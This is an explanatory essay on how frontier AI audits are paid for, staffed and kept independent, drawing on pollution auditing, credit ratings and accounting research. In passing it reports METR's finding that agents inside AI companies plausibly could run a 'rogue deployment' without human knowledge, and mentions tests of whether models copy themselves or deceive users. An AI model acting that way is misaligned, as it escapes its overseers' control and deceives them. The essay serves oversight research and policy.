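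The effect was larger for complex deals with many slices and for deals from the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Both patterns are consistent with agencies doing favours when they are unlikely to be caught. Outsiders find it harder to spot a generous rating of a complicated product, and few borrowers default in a boom. Frontier AI models are at least as hard for outsiders to assess as these deals, and a generous audit may go unnoticed for years if the harm it overlooks is rare.

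Efing and Hau could not randomly assign rating agencies to issuers, so their result has two possible explanations. The agencies may have given their best clients better ratings than they deserved, or the issuers may have given more business to agencies that were already lenient towards them. The difference matters little for choosing an AI auditor, because taking the choice away from the audited company would address both problems.

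Other research on ratings supports this. Efing and Hau cite a comparison in which ratings from Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by its subscribers, were more accurate and more timely than Moody's. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's bond ratings from 1980 to 2010. Structured products, the agency's largest source of revenue between 2000 and 2008, defaulted unusually often compared with other debt that had similar ratings.

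A rating agency's shareholders may also influence its ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, compared Moody's with Standard & Poor's before and after Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000. Afterwards, Moody's ratings became more favourable to issuers than Standard & Poor's, especially where its conflict of interest was greater. Issuers had chosen and paid Moody's both before and after the sale, so the change suggests that pressure to increase revenue makes an existing conflict worse. An AI auditor that takes money from investors who want fast growth could likewise become more favourable to its clients.

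### Bias that auditors do not notice

The auditors in Gujarat who invented readings did so knowingly, but an auditor may also sincerely believe a conclusion that suits the client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this moral seduction in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

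In laboratory experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that being affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer biased participants' private judgements as well as their public statements. This happened even when participants had clear incentives to be objective in private. The researchers conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments, rather than just slanting their public statements out of loyalty.

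This is consistent with the trial in Gujarat, where better incentives made auditors much more accurate, because those auditors could read the true value off an instrument and only had to decide whether to report it. Better incentives can get someone to report a number they already have, but they do less for someone who has misread ambiguous evidence without realising it. AI audits involve both kinds of work. An engineer runs a benchmark and gets a score, and an auditor then has to judge whether that score is reassuring. Bonuses and penalties may keep the engineer honest, but the auditor probably needs to have no stake in the result from the start.

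Laboratory participants have much less at stake than professional auditors, but they also have less training in resisting bias and no professional reputation to protect. The experiments therefore show that unnoticed bias is possible, but they cannot be used to estimate how large it would be in an AI audit.

### Consulting work and the collapse of Enron

The best-known case of a conflicted auditor is Arthur Andersen, which in the early 2000s earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the American energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. The case alone does not prove that the fees caused the audit failure, because nobody can observe what Andersen would have done without them, and an auditor with no consulting work may also miss or tolerate fraud.

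Larger samples give some support to the concern. In a study of audit offices described by Mendoza School of Business, audit quality fell once other services made up about a quarter of the fees an office received from its audit clients. This is a statistical association, but it suggests that a little consulting may be harmless and that the danger grows with its share of income. A rule for AI auditors could cap such income or require auditors to publish the share.

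Consulting could also weaken audits without any threat from a client. If advising other companies becomes more profitable than auditing, the firm may come to neglect its audits. The American audit regulator has raised this concern about the largest accounting firms. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler, 2018) examines it using experimental markets that separate auditors who consult for the companies they audit from those who consult only for others. Most rules on auditor independence address only the first group. Accounting firms reply that what their staff learn from consulting makes them better auditors. This is plausible in AI too, where a tester who has helped build safeguards may know best how they fail.

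### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require outside audits of commercial AI systems. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to select job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish a summary. The law leaves the employer or the tool's vendor to find and pay the auditor. Under city rules, the auditor cannot have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

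Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the scheme had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors found it very hard to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

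In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance with the law. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

New York's experience shows that rules about the auditor's finances achieve little if companies can decide whether they need an audit and what data the auditor sees. It is not evidence about whether payment makes auditors lenient, because neither source measured that. The tools are also much simpler than frontier models, and the required audit mainly calculates how often a tool selects people from different groups.

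### Other ways to pay for AI audits

The alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor directly differ in who chooses the auditor, who provides the money, what conflict of interest remains and how steady the auditor's income is. In some, the company still bears the cost but no longer controls the payment.

#### A levy on the industry

Under a levy, AI companies must by law pay a fee to the state, and a public body uses the money to carry out audits or appoint auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees, both for government institutes and for outside auditors. They also suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. Gujarat's scheme since 2015 is similar in that the plants must pay a fixed price and have no say in which auditor receives it.

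If a public body appoints the auditor and a levy on AI companies funds the work, the auditor has no reason to please the company it examines, though it has some reason to please the public body. The public body could become too attached to the industry's prosperity, since its income depends on the levy. This risk is greater in frontier AI than in most industries, because a handful of companies would pay nearly all of the levy, and a threat by one of them to move abroad would put part of the public body's budget at risk. Otherwise the funding is fairly steady, because companies cannot withhold it after a critical report and it doesn't compete with schools and hospitals for money in the yearly government budget.

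#### A pooled fund

In a plan published by Tech Policy Press in 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose a common fund that would itself select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The plan assumes that the top companies each spend $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie consider this comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

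An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable, and move assessors to another company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

No single company could reward or punish an assessor through the fund, but the industry would still supply most of the money, including the first capital through the Frontier Model Forum. An independent administrator gives only partial protection if all contributors dislike the same kind of finding, such as that safeguards are weak across the industry. The plan describes no legal duty to contribute, so a company could leave after a bad report. Contributions would also shrink if investment in AI fell. A law that made membership compulsory would prevent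 companies from leaving and make the fund close to a levy.

Another difference is that the Gujarat trial assigned auditors by lottery, whereas the fund's staff would choose them, so auditors could try to satisfy the staff's preferences. Koivula and Tlaie do not propose a lottery, and there is a good reason not to use one for specialised work, because a draw might send an expert on biological weapons to examine a company's network security. A fund could draw lots among the assessors qualified for each task, if there are enough of them.

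#### Payment by insurers

An insurer that covers an AI company's liability has to pay if the company's model causes harm, so it has a reason to hire an auditor who will accurately assess how dangerous the model is. The insurer would choose the auditor, or at least decide whose reports it accepts, and the company would pay for the audit through its premium. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies are a precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded what became the first TÜV, an association to inspect and insure boilers.

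However, an insurer has little reason to examine losses it would not have to pay for, such as harm that the policy excludes or the part of a catastrophe that exceeds the policy's limit. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about these losses. An insurer also competes for customers, so it may not insist on an audit that a rival would waive. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks, unlike car accidents, are global and affect many parties at once, and that insurance would create the right incentives only if the law clearly made developers liable for harm.

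Insurance would give auditors a steady income if companies had to carry it, but for now the market is unsettled. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require explicit AI cover from the frontier companies they buy from. Insurance could pay for many audits of ordinary failures, but audits of the rarest and worst failures would still need another source of money.

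#### Public budgets

A legislature can also pay for audits from general taxation, with a public body doing the work or hiring others. The companies then have no financial leverage over the auditor. The remaining conflict of interest is with the government that sets the budget. A change of minister or budget cuts can interrupt the work even if nobody intends to influence an audit.

Gujarat shows the risk of relying on public money alone. Its regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and, according to 3ie, had too few staff to inspect all the polluting firms, so the court had turned to private auditors. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, so a public budget could cover a larger share of the audits if the public body can hire enough staff.

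#### Philanthropy

Donors pay for a large part of today's independent testing. The companies cannot cut off this income, but donors have their own views about which risks deserve attention, and some made their money in the technology industry. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the growing demand.

A company can also choose among donor-funded evaluators as easily as among paid ones, because even a well-funded non-profit needs an invitation to see anything confidential. METR took no fee for its report on the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI chose to invite it and decided how long the invitation would last. Philanthropy is most useful for developing new tests and for examining models that anyone can download, since neither requires a company's permission.

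Funding audits through a levy and having a public body appoint the auditor comes closest to removing the company's control, because the company can neither choose the auditor nor withhold the fee. A pooled fund could start sooner because it needs no legislation, and it would be a reasonable first step if its administrators were independent of the contributors.

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

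A different remedy leaves companies free to choose and pay their auditors, but supervises the auditors they can choose from. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for special fields, so that an organisation could be certified for, say, cybersecurity but not biology. Their "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit rather than a government agency, which would let it adapt more quickly. The government would give final approval to its standards, which would lend it legitimacy.

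The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the Enron scandal. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The law also limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

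The old system in Gujarat shows that accreditation achieves little by itself. The regulator could withdraw auditors' certificates, but it rarely had independent measurements to prove that a report was false. Supervision became effective when somebody went back to the plants and measured again. If a body that supervises AI auditors only reviewed paperwork, it could detect careless auditors but hardly any lenient ones. It would therefore have to repeat a random sample of their tests, which would require its own staff, computing power and access to the version of the model that the first auditor examined.

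Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on audit quality and publish the results. Investors and insurers lose money when an audit is wrong, so they are better sponsors than the companies. If the companies paid for most of the checks, the people checking the audits would have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit.

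### Would a change of payer be enough?

Some people doubt that changing who formally selects the auditor has much effect. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the power to appoint auditors from managers to a committee of the company's board. *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) is a study of how a large company chose a new auditor under rules of this kind. The managers still had the most influence on the decision, and the competing audit firms worked hard to convince the managers that they would be responsive.

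This finding comes from one company, but the mechanism is plausible. Managers know more about the audit than board members do, and they will have to work with whoever gets the job. The finding counts against reforms that move the decision from one part of the company to another. It counts much less against a lottery or a public appointment, because managers then have nobody inside the company to lobby. But even an auditor appointed from outside depends on managers for documents, interviews and explanations of how the systems work. Outside appointment therefore needs to come with a right of access, or the company can still cooperate more with the auditors it likes.

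Rating agencies have long answered their critics by pointing to reputation. They argue that an agency that sells flattering ratings will lose the trust of investors, making its ratings worthless to issuers too. The same should hold for AI auditors, since a company that wants to reassure regulators or large customers gains little from a report by an organisation known to approve everything. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices. They also think reputation gives better incentives in concentrated markets, where a few large auditors have more to lose.

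But reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict only if readers can eventually tell a strict report from a lenient one, and care about the difference. Efing and Hau cite theoretical work suggesting that reputation fails when many investors simply trust the ratings, or when rules reward investors for holding highly rated debt whether or not the rating is right. The second situation could easily arise in AI. If a law required an audit regardless of its quality, the company would want the cheapest report that satisfied the law, much as the plants in Gujarat did. As for concentration, three agencies dominated the ratings market, and the favours that Efing and Hau measured came from all three.

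A third doubt is how far Gujarat's remedy can be applied to frontier AI. The colleges that re-checked the auditors measured the same pollutant with the same technology at the same outlet, so the researchers could judge an auditor's accuracy by comparing the two readings. Nobody can check a judgement that a company's safety plan is adequate in this way, because two honest experts may disagree and no measurement can settle which of them is right. Bonuses for accuracy would be even harder to introduce, because they need a true value to compare with. An auditor who earned a bonus for agreeing with a second opinion might learn to guess that opinion.

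Part of an AI audit can still be re-checked. A second team can run the same benchmark on the same model, confirm that the first team ran all the tests it reported, and look for results that it left out. This would expose the equivalent of an invented pollution reading. For judgements, the supervisor could have two teams assess the same evidence separately and publish their disagreements. It could also check the judgements against later events, as researchers did with credit ratings. Efing and Hau cite a study which found that rating agencies often adjusted the results of their own computer models by hand, and that the adjusted ratings later had larger downgrades. But researchers can compare ratings with thousands of defaults, while serious AI incidents are still too few and too varied to show which auditors are habitually generous.

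The choice of auditor matters more because judgements are hard to re-check. When others can easily repeat the work, a company-chosen auditor who cheats runs a real risk of being caught, so it matters less who pays. Otherwise, readers have little to rely on except the auditor's lack of a motive to mislead them.

Random assignment also has drawbacks that were minor in Gujarat, where an auditor needed about a day per visit and enough audit firms wanted the work that the researchers had to ration it. Examining a frontier AI company takes much longer, because the auditor has to learn how its systems and decision-making work. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year at a time, so that it doesn't have to start again with every audit. A fixed term of several years would also protect the auditor from dismissal after a critical report. The term would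 ideally be non-renewable, because an auditor hoping for a second term has a reason to please whoever decides on it.

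## What resources an auditor needs

An auditor needs staff, money, computing power, software tools and time to examine a frontier model, and even an independent auditor can lack these resources. Stein and colleagues include flexibility in their definition of resources, meaning how readily the auditor can redirect what it has or obtain more. Suppose two institutes employ 50 engineers each, but one can bring in outside experts within a week while the other takes half a year to fill a post. If three companies release new models in the same month, the first institute might be able to examine them all, but the second probably couldn't.

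Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies prepare for busy periods by keeping more staff than they usually need, or by maintaining a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms. Framework agreements, which settle the terms before any particular job comes up, would let them appoint these experts faster. Extra staff are expensive in quiet months. A pool is cheaper, but its members may all be busy at once, because other auditors would also need them when many new models are released.

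### Resources, competence and access

A large accounting firm has resources, including money and thousands of employees, but lacks competence and access. Few of its employees know how to draw out a language model's dangerous abilities, and an AI company may refuse to show them an unreleased model. A university virologist may be able to tell immediately whether a model's laboratory advice would work, but have no engineers to run thousands of questions through the model and no budget for computing time.

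METR has had unusually good access. For its Frontier Risk Report, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and some non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. But only one staff member worked on METR's March 2026 test of part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, which took three weeks, according to METR's *Updates*.

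An auditor with good access also needs resources to protect what it sees. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later systematically probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that stored a company's model weights, or a set of questions about biological weapons, would be a more attractive target and would need stronger defences. To maintain them, it would need security specialists, who cost as much as other engineers, in addition to the people who test models.

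An auditor that lacks competence can use money to build it, though slowly, because experts in frontier models are scarce and training new ones takes time. Money helps much less with access, because an auditor can't buy access to an unreleased model from a company that is unwilling to sell it.

### How much work one model takes

In the first half of 2024, Stein and colleagues estimated the staff needed to audit a single model. They divided the audit into tasks and asked specialists how many people each task would take, and for how long. Of the eleven who replied, three worked at AI companies, three in regulators' teams that audited advanced AI, three at non-profits that did the same, and two at academic institutions.

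The estimates cover collecting and judging the evidence for one new model, or for a significant update to an existing one. They come in two sets, one for usual practice in 2024 and one for what would be needed one to three years later if the audit were highly critical. The table shows the second set for a selection of tasks. A person-month is one full-time equivalent (FTE) working for a month.

| Task | Staff and time | Person-months |
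|---|---|---|
| Documenting how the company manages quality | 1–3 FTE for 2–8 weeks | 0.5–5.5 |
| Penetration tests and other security tests | 2–5 FTE for a month | 2–5 |
| Documenting how the company trained and tested the model | 1–2 FTE for a month | 1–2 |
| Automated benchmarks | 1–3 FTE for a week | 0.2–0.7 |
| Benchmarks with hand-written prompts | 2–5 FTE for a week | 0.5–1.2 |
| Adversarial testing by experts | 10–100 FTE for a month | 10–100 |
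| Drawing out abilities and tendencies with added tools | 10–100 FTE for a month | 10–100 |
| Studies of how people use the model | 10–100 FTE for a month | 10–100 |
| Studies of effects on society | 10–100 FTE for a month | 10–100 |
| Judging the model tests and recommending changes | 3–20 FTE for a month | 3–20 |
| Managing the model tests | 2–5 FTE for a month | 2–5 |

Automated benchmarks need little labour because engineers can reuse the same questions and software. In adversarial testing, experts on chemical, biological or nuclear threats spend a long time searching the model for specific dangerous abilities. To draw out abilities and tendencies, engineers add software around the model and check, for example, whether it can copy itself to other computers or deceives its users. Studies of people and society involve behavioural experiments, pilot projects and simulations.

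If a model needs all four of these larger tasks, they take 40 to 400 person-months in total, or roughly three to 33 years for one person. Documentation, benchmarks, judging and management bring the total to about 47 to 430 person-months, so the four large tasks make up around nine-tenths of the work. Based on the same table, a governance audit that leaves out the training data would take one to nine person-months, and a cybersecurity audit would take three and a half to nine. The number of people an auditor needs therefore depends mostly on how much open-ended model testing it plans to do.

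The number of people an auditor needs also depends on the deadline. Carrying out the four tasks at the same time takes 40 to 400 people for a month. An auditor with only 10 to 100 people could do them one after another, but that would take four months, and a company about to release a model is unlikely to wait that long unless the law requires it to.

### How far to trust the estimate

Each range is an 80% confidence interval, so on average one true value in five should fall outside its range. The total of 40 to 400 is harder to interpret, because it would reach either extreme only if all four tasks came in at the same end of their ranges. This could happen if one cause affected all four, such as a model with many new abilities that need investigating. If the tasks varied independently, the total would more likely fall in between.

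The specialists stressed the uncertainty, saying that the work depends on whether the testing software is ready, how new the model's abilities are and how deeply the auditor examines each risk. Stein and colleagues assume elsewhere in the study that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. On that assumption, a team of 100 would examine eight or more threats at once, which may explain part of the tenfold width of the ranges.

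Only eleven specialists gave estimates, and several had an interest in the result. Regulators and non-profits that audit AI can use a high estimate to ask for bigger budgets. But these specialists were among the few people in 2024 who had done the work, so leaving them out would hardly have improved the estimate. The published table gives one range per task, so readers can't see whether the company employees and the auditors disagreed.

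A more serious limitation is that the large figures are projections. For a month of studying how people use a model, the table gives fewer than five FTE as usual practice in 2024 and projects 10 to 100. Since the projection covers roughly 2025 to 2027, evaluations from 2026 offer a partial check. The exercise at Anthropic took one person three weeks. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents internally, or about six person-weeks. For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, three people spent six days at OpenAI, although the analysis and writing took them longer.

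All of these are far below ten person-months. They do not refute the projection, because the tests covered only monitoring systems or a single incident, and the projection describes how much work a thorough audit would need, not how much auditors would actually do. But both monitoring tests uncovered new vulnerabilities, so a few skilled people with good access can find real faults. Such a small team can't give much assurance that it has found most of them, and the higher figures are more plausible for an audit that aims to do so.

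AI tools may also change how much labour an audit needs. METR uses AI models in its own engineering as well as in its evaluations. If models do more of the work of writing test software and reading logs, a future audit could need fewer person-months than the specialists expected. It could also need far more computing power, which their estimate did not include.

### From person-months to money

Stein and colleagues also list salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 a year for the kind of engineer that a model audit requires, according to two American salary websites in 2024. At that pay, the low estimate of 40 person-months costs about $500,000 to $600,000, and the high estimate of 400 costs $5 million to $6 million. These sums exclude office space, security, management and the employer's other costs. People with experience of frontier models can also earn more than an ordinary engineer.

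An auditor needs to budget for computing power as well as staff, and the computing power can cost more. METR used free credits worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation, enough to pay one of these engineers for more than two years. Investigators of an incident may have to run a model many times to find out why its agents behaved as they did, and the model processes a lot of text each time it runs a long task.

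Audits also cost more at higher AI Assurance Levels, because an auditor that takes less on trust needs more people for longer. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make the two highest levels technically feasible and cost-effective.

One audit is not enough, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose thorough periodic assessments of slow-changing areas such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fast. Automated checks cost little to repeat, but somebody has to build and maintain them and investigate the alarms. A company at the frontier would therefore need auditors more or less permanently, and the price of a single examination understates what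 a year of auditing would cost.

### What auditors have now

METR publishes information about its funding and staff that can be compared with these estimates. In August 2026 it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The money is for studying what AI agents can do unsupervised, tracking whether AI systems speed up their own development, evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents. METR's website lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff.

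If all 27 technical staff worked on nothing else, 40 person-months of testing would take them about six weeks. 400 person-months would take almost 15 months, by which time the model might have fallen too far behind the best systems to count as frontier AI. The commitments, however, would pay the salaries for at least eleven examinations at the high estimate. For METR, at least, people seem to be scarcer than money. Even if a large donation doubled an evaluator's budget in a day, it could take years to double the number of people who know how to test a frontier model.

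METR's publications show how thinly this staff is spread. Between March and early November 2026, it published eight reviews, evaluations or tests of Anthropic and OpenAI, six of them about Anthropic. On 22 September it published an evaluation of a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report followed on 20 October and 5 November, so readers of that report waited roughly two months or more for an outside opinion on it. It is unclear from the dates whether a lack of staff, negotiations over confidential material or the difficulty of the subject caused the delay.

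Government institutes draw on some of the same people. The European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance on risks from loss of control, under a contract that provides a small part of METR's income. The UK AI Security Institute is both a partner and a funder of METR. In the United States, METR belongs to a consortium convened by NIST, the standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Adding the institutes' capacity to that of the non-profits would therefore count some evaluators more than once. The institutes can call on METR's specialists without recruiting them, but if several governments wanted help with an urgent case in the same week, METR could not send the same people to all of them.

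The AI Office's tender for outside expertise, one example of public spending on specialised work, offers €9.08 million across six lots, an average of about €1.5 million per lot. At the salaries above, that would pay for roughly one month of expert adversarial testing by 100 people, the top of the range. A winning group also has to write descriptions of threats and build benchmarks, so it must have considerably less to spend on testing any one model. Each lot can therefore fund a small team to develop and apply tests, but not repeated examinations on the scale of the high estimate.

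### How scarcity lowers the quality of an audit

A model can look safer than it is if the auditor lacks time or computing power. In one week, an auditor can run a benchmark of biology questions once with standard instructions. With a month and more computing power, it can also repeat the test, rephrase the questions and give the model a web browser or gene-analysis software. Some of these attempts may reveal an ability that the first run missed. If the auditor doesn't make them, it can truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability, but readers won't know whether more testing would have found one. Audit reports should therefore state how many person-weeks and how much computing power went into the tests.

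A lack of resources can also cause false alarms. If a model gives one worrying answer on the last day of a test, the auditor may have to report it without finding out whether it was a fluke. A false alarm is less dangerous than missing a dangerous ability, but it delays useful products, and the companies affected will trust the next audit less.

Accounting has more research on overstretched auditors than AI does. Afzali, Afzali and Ittonen (2024), in *Distracted auditors, audit effort, and earnings quality*, hypothesise that an audit office with financially distressed clients works under greater time pressure and gives less attention to its healthy clients. Dou and Zhang (2018), in *Distracted Auditors*, studied temporarily distracted offices and compared clients that lost much of their auditor's attention with those that did not. The neglected clients' abnormal returns, the part of a change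 in share price that general market movements do not explain, were 0.2 percentage points lower. The gap was larger when the distraction was strong or the client was relatively unimportant to the office.

An effect of 0.2 points is small, and it measures investors' reactions rather than the number of errors auditors missed. It is still instructive, because an auditor short of staff has to neglect something. In frontier AI, that would probably be a smaller developer or a risk that is not in the news. An incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack can happen without warning, and the specialists who can investigate it are likely to be busy with another examination.

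Growth can strain auditors as well. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015), in *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks Due to Gains and Losses*, found that winning or losing a major client caused a short-term shock to an office's capacity to supply high-quality audits. An AI evaluator that wins its first large contract is in a similar position, because its experienced staff must train newcomers while doing the extra work. This is an argument for phasing in mandatory audits over a few years, since requiring them of every frontier developer at once would make demand peak when auditors had the least experience.

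Accounting had a sudden shortage of auditor capacity in 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed and its clients had to move to other firms. *Auditor Capacity Stress and Audit Quality* (Hansen, Kumar and Sullivan, 2008) used market evidence from Andersen's indictment to study how such strain affects audits. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) found that misstatements by Andersen's former clients were discovered faster than those by comparable companies that had kept their auditors. This suggests that strain isn't the only thing that matters.

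Singer and Zhang interpret this as evidence that audits get worse when an auditor stays with a client for a long time. The new auditors had more work than usual, but they were also seeing the accounts for the first time. They may have been especially suspicious of anything Andersen had approved, in which case the result is weaker evidence about long relationships in general. For AI, it is a reason not to keep the same auditor indefinitely, even when auditors are scarce.

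### Borrowing from the audited company

An auditor without enough resources can get them from the company it examines. In frontier AI, the resource companies most commonly provide is free use of their models. Developers measure this use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have provided METR with access and tokens.

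Free tokens are less tempting than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them, and one company's tokens don't work on a rival's models. But METR also uses them for research and engineering, so a company that withdrew them after a harsh report could slow work unrelated to the audit. An evaluator could limit this risk by accepting free tokens only to audit the company that provides them, and buying the rest.

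METR could afford to pay for the credits it used in the Hugging Face case, which were worth less than 1% of the commitments it announced that August. For models already on the market, paying the list price would be a cheap way to remove a reasonable doubt about its independence. Unreleased models are more difficult, because only the developer can supply them. Unless the developer hands over the weights, the auditor has to run its tests on computers the developer owns or rents, and more money for auditors would not change that. A contract or a law could reduce this dependence by fixing the amount of computing power in advance and letting the auditor use it without asking permission for each test.

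If an auditor's tests run on the company's machines, the company may see the questions. It could then train its next model to answer them well, which would make the test useless. AVERI and Google tried a way to avoid this problem with Google's Gemini. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google never saw AVERI's test questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights. The method relied on hardware attestation, in which a chip supplies cryptographic proof of the software it is running. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results, and it then gave Google a confidential report.

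This was a pilot with small-scale quantitative results, and no safety score for Gemini became public. MINT Research notes that the pilot could not verify everything and still required some trust in Google. The method keeps the company from learning the questions, which is valuable for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, but the company can still refuse to take part again.

Tools are easier to obtain outside the company being audited. Stein and colleagues recommend that auditors develop their tests on open models, which anyone can download and run, and then transfer them to closed models. They also want public institutes to support common standards such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for running evaluations. An auditor that arrives with working software needs less help from the company and less time on its premises. The company will still have to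 provide some tools, for example when the auditor is testing the company's own monitoring system.

Of the resources an auditor borrows from the company, its engineers are the hardest to do without, because nobody else knows the company's systems as well. Stein and colleagues expect AI companies to help collect evidence in every kind of audit, and for the most demanding model tests they suggest a joint team of government officials, publicly appointed experts and senior company staff. The risk to the auditor's independence depends on what the company's staff do in such a team. An engineer who connects the auditor's software to the model saves time. But the company is partly auditing itself if the same engineer decides which version of the model the auditor sees, or explains away a strange result before anyone has investigated it.

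Auditors could get some of this help from one another. When one organisation lacks the necessary breadth, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia, so that a firm with strong engineers could work with a non-profit that understands biology. Knowledge of the company's systems would still have to come from the company's staff. The auditor could check the staff's help by rerunning a sample of its tests without them on the model that the company releases.

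## Criticality: when an audit needs an independent auditor

Independent auditors with enough staff are scarce, so governments have to decide which audits need them most. Stein and colleagues base this decision on criticality, which combines harm to outsiders, uncertainty of risk, cost of verification and sensitivity of information.

NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, also links audits to risk. Its *Required Evaluations* (2024) supports requiring independent evaluations "where warranted" and acknowledges objections to requirements that ignore risk. Critics of mandatory audits told the agency that standards were lacking and that small businesses would struggle with the cost, which one commenter put at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some commenters accepted that high-risk systems need more scrutiny but wanted the law to require internal assessments instead of independent audits. Requiring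 an independent auditor therefore needs a justification beyond high risk.

### The four factors and their proxies

Stein and colleagues could not measure the four factors directly, so they chose a proxy for each, using sources any researcher can consult. They then rated each factor as low, medium or high.

**Harm to outsiders** depends on how severe an accident would be and how many third parties it could affect. As a proxy, the researchers used the UK's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that the government scores by impact and likelihood. They looked up the most relevant event for each industry in the 2023 edition. For nuclear cybersecurity, this was a civil nuclear accident, which they rated as high harm because of its catastrophic impact, despite a likelihood below 0.2%. An event with a moderate or smaller impact and a likelihood below 5% counts as low harm. The researchers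 preferred the register to liability insurance data because it covers the effects on society as a whole.

**Uncertainty of risk** means how predictable the dangers are and how clear the methods for measuring them are. As a proxy, the researchers used the relevant standards from the International Organization for Standardization. Uncertainty is low if the standards total fewer than 2,000 pages and fewer than half of them are still under development. The researchers reasoned that riskier industries need more standards and probably have more undiscovered risks, and that young industries are still writing their standards.

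The volume of standards is the least convincing proxy for uncertainty, because a long list of standards can also mean that engineers understand a technology well. Civil aviation has 345 relevant standards, with only 28 more in progress, yet its uncertainty is medium on this measure. Accounting has 106 pages of standards, and its uncertainty is low.

**Cost of verification** is what it takes to establish that a company follows the rules. Stein and colleagues measured it by how invasive the test procedure is, because they could not get data on the average price of an audit in each industry. Checking a system's logic from outside or simulating its use counts as low. On-site inspections and experiments in a stand-in environment count as medium, and experiments under real conditions, such as test flights, count as high.

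**Sensitivity of information** is the damage someone could do with the information the auditor needs. The proxy is the strictest access rule a government applies to that information. Sensitivity is low if there are no restrictions, medium if only people in the firm with a legitimate interest may see the information, and high if they must also pass security checks.

### Scores for nine industries

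Each score in the table is the average of the four ratings that Stein and colleagues gave that industry, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. Nuclear cybersecurity, for example, scores (3 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2.5. The last column shows the researchers' ranking of the regimes by how much of the auditing public bodies do, with 1 for the most.

| Audit | Harm | Uncertainty | Verification | Sensitivity | Score | Public role |
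|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Civil aviation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Medical devices | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Online platforms | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 5 |
| Radio devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 7 |
| Company accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 |
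| Financial securities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 |

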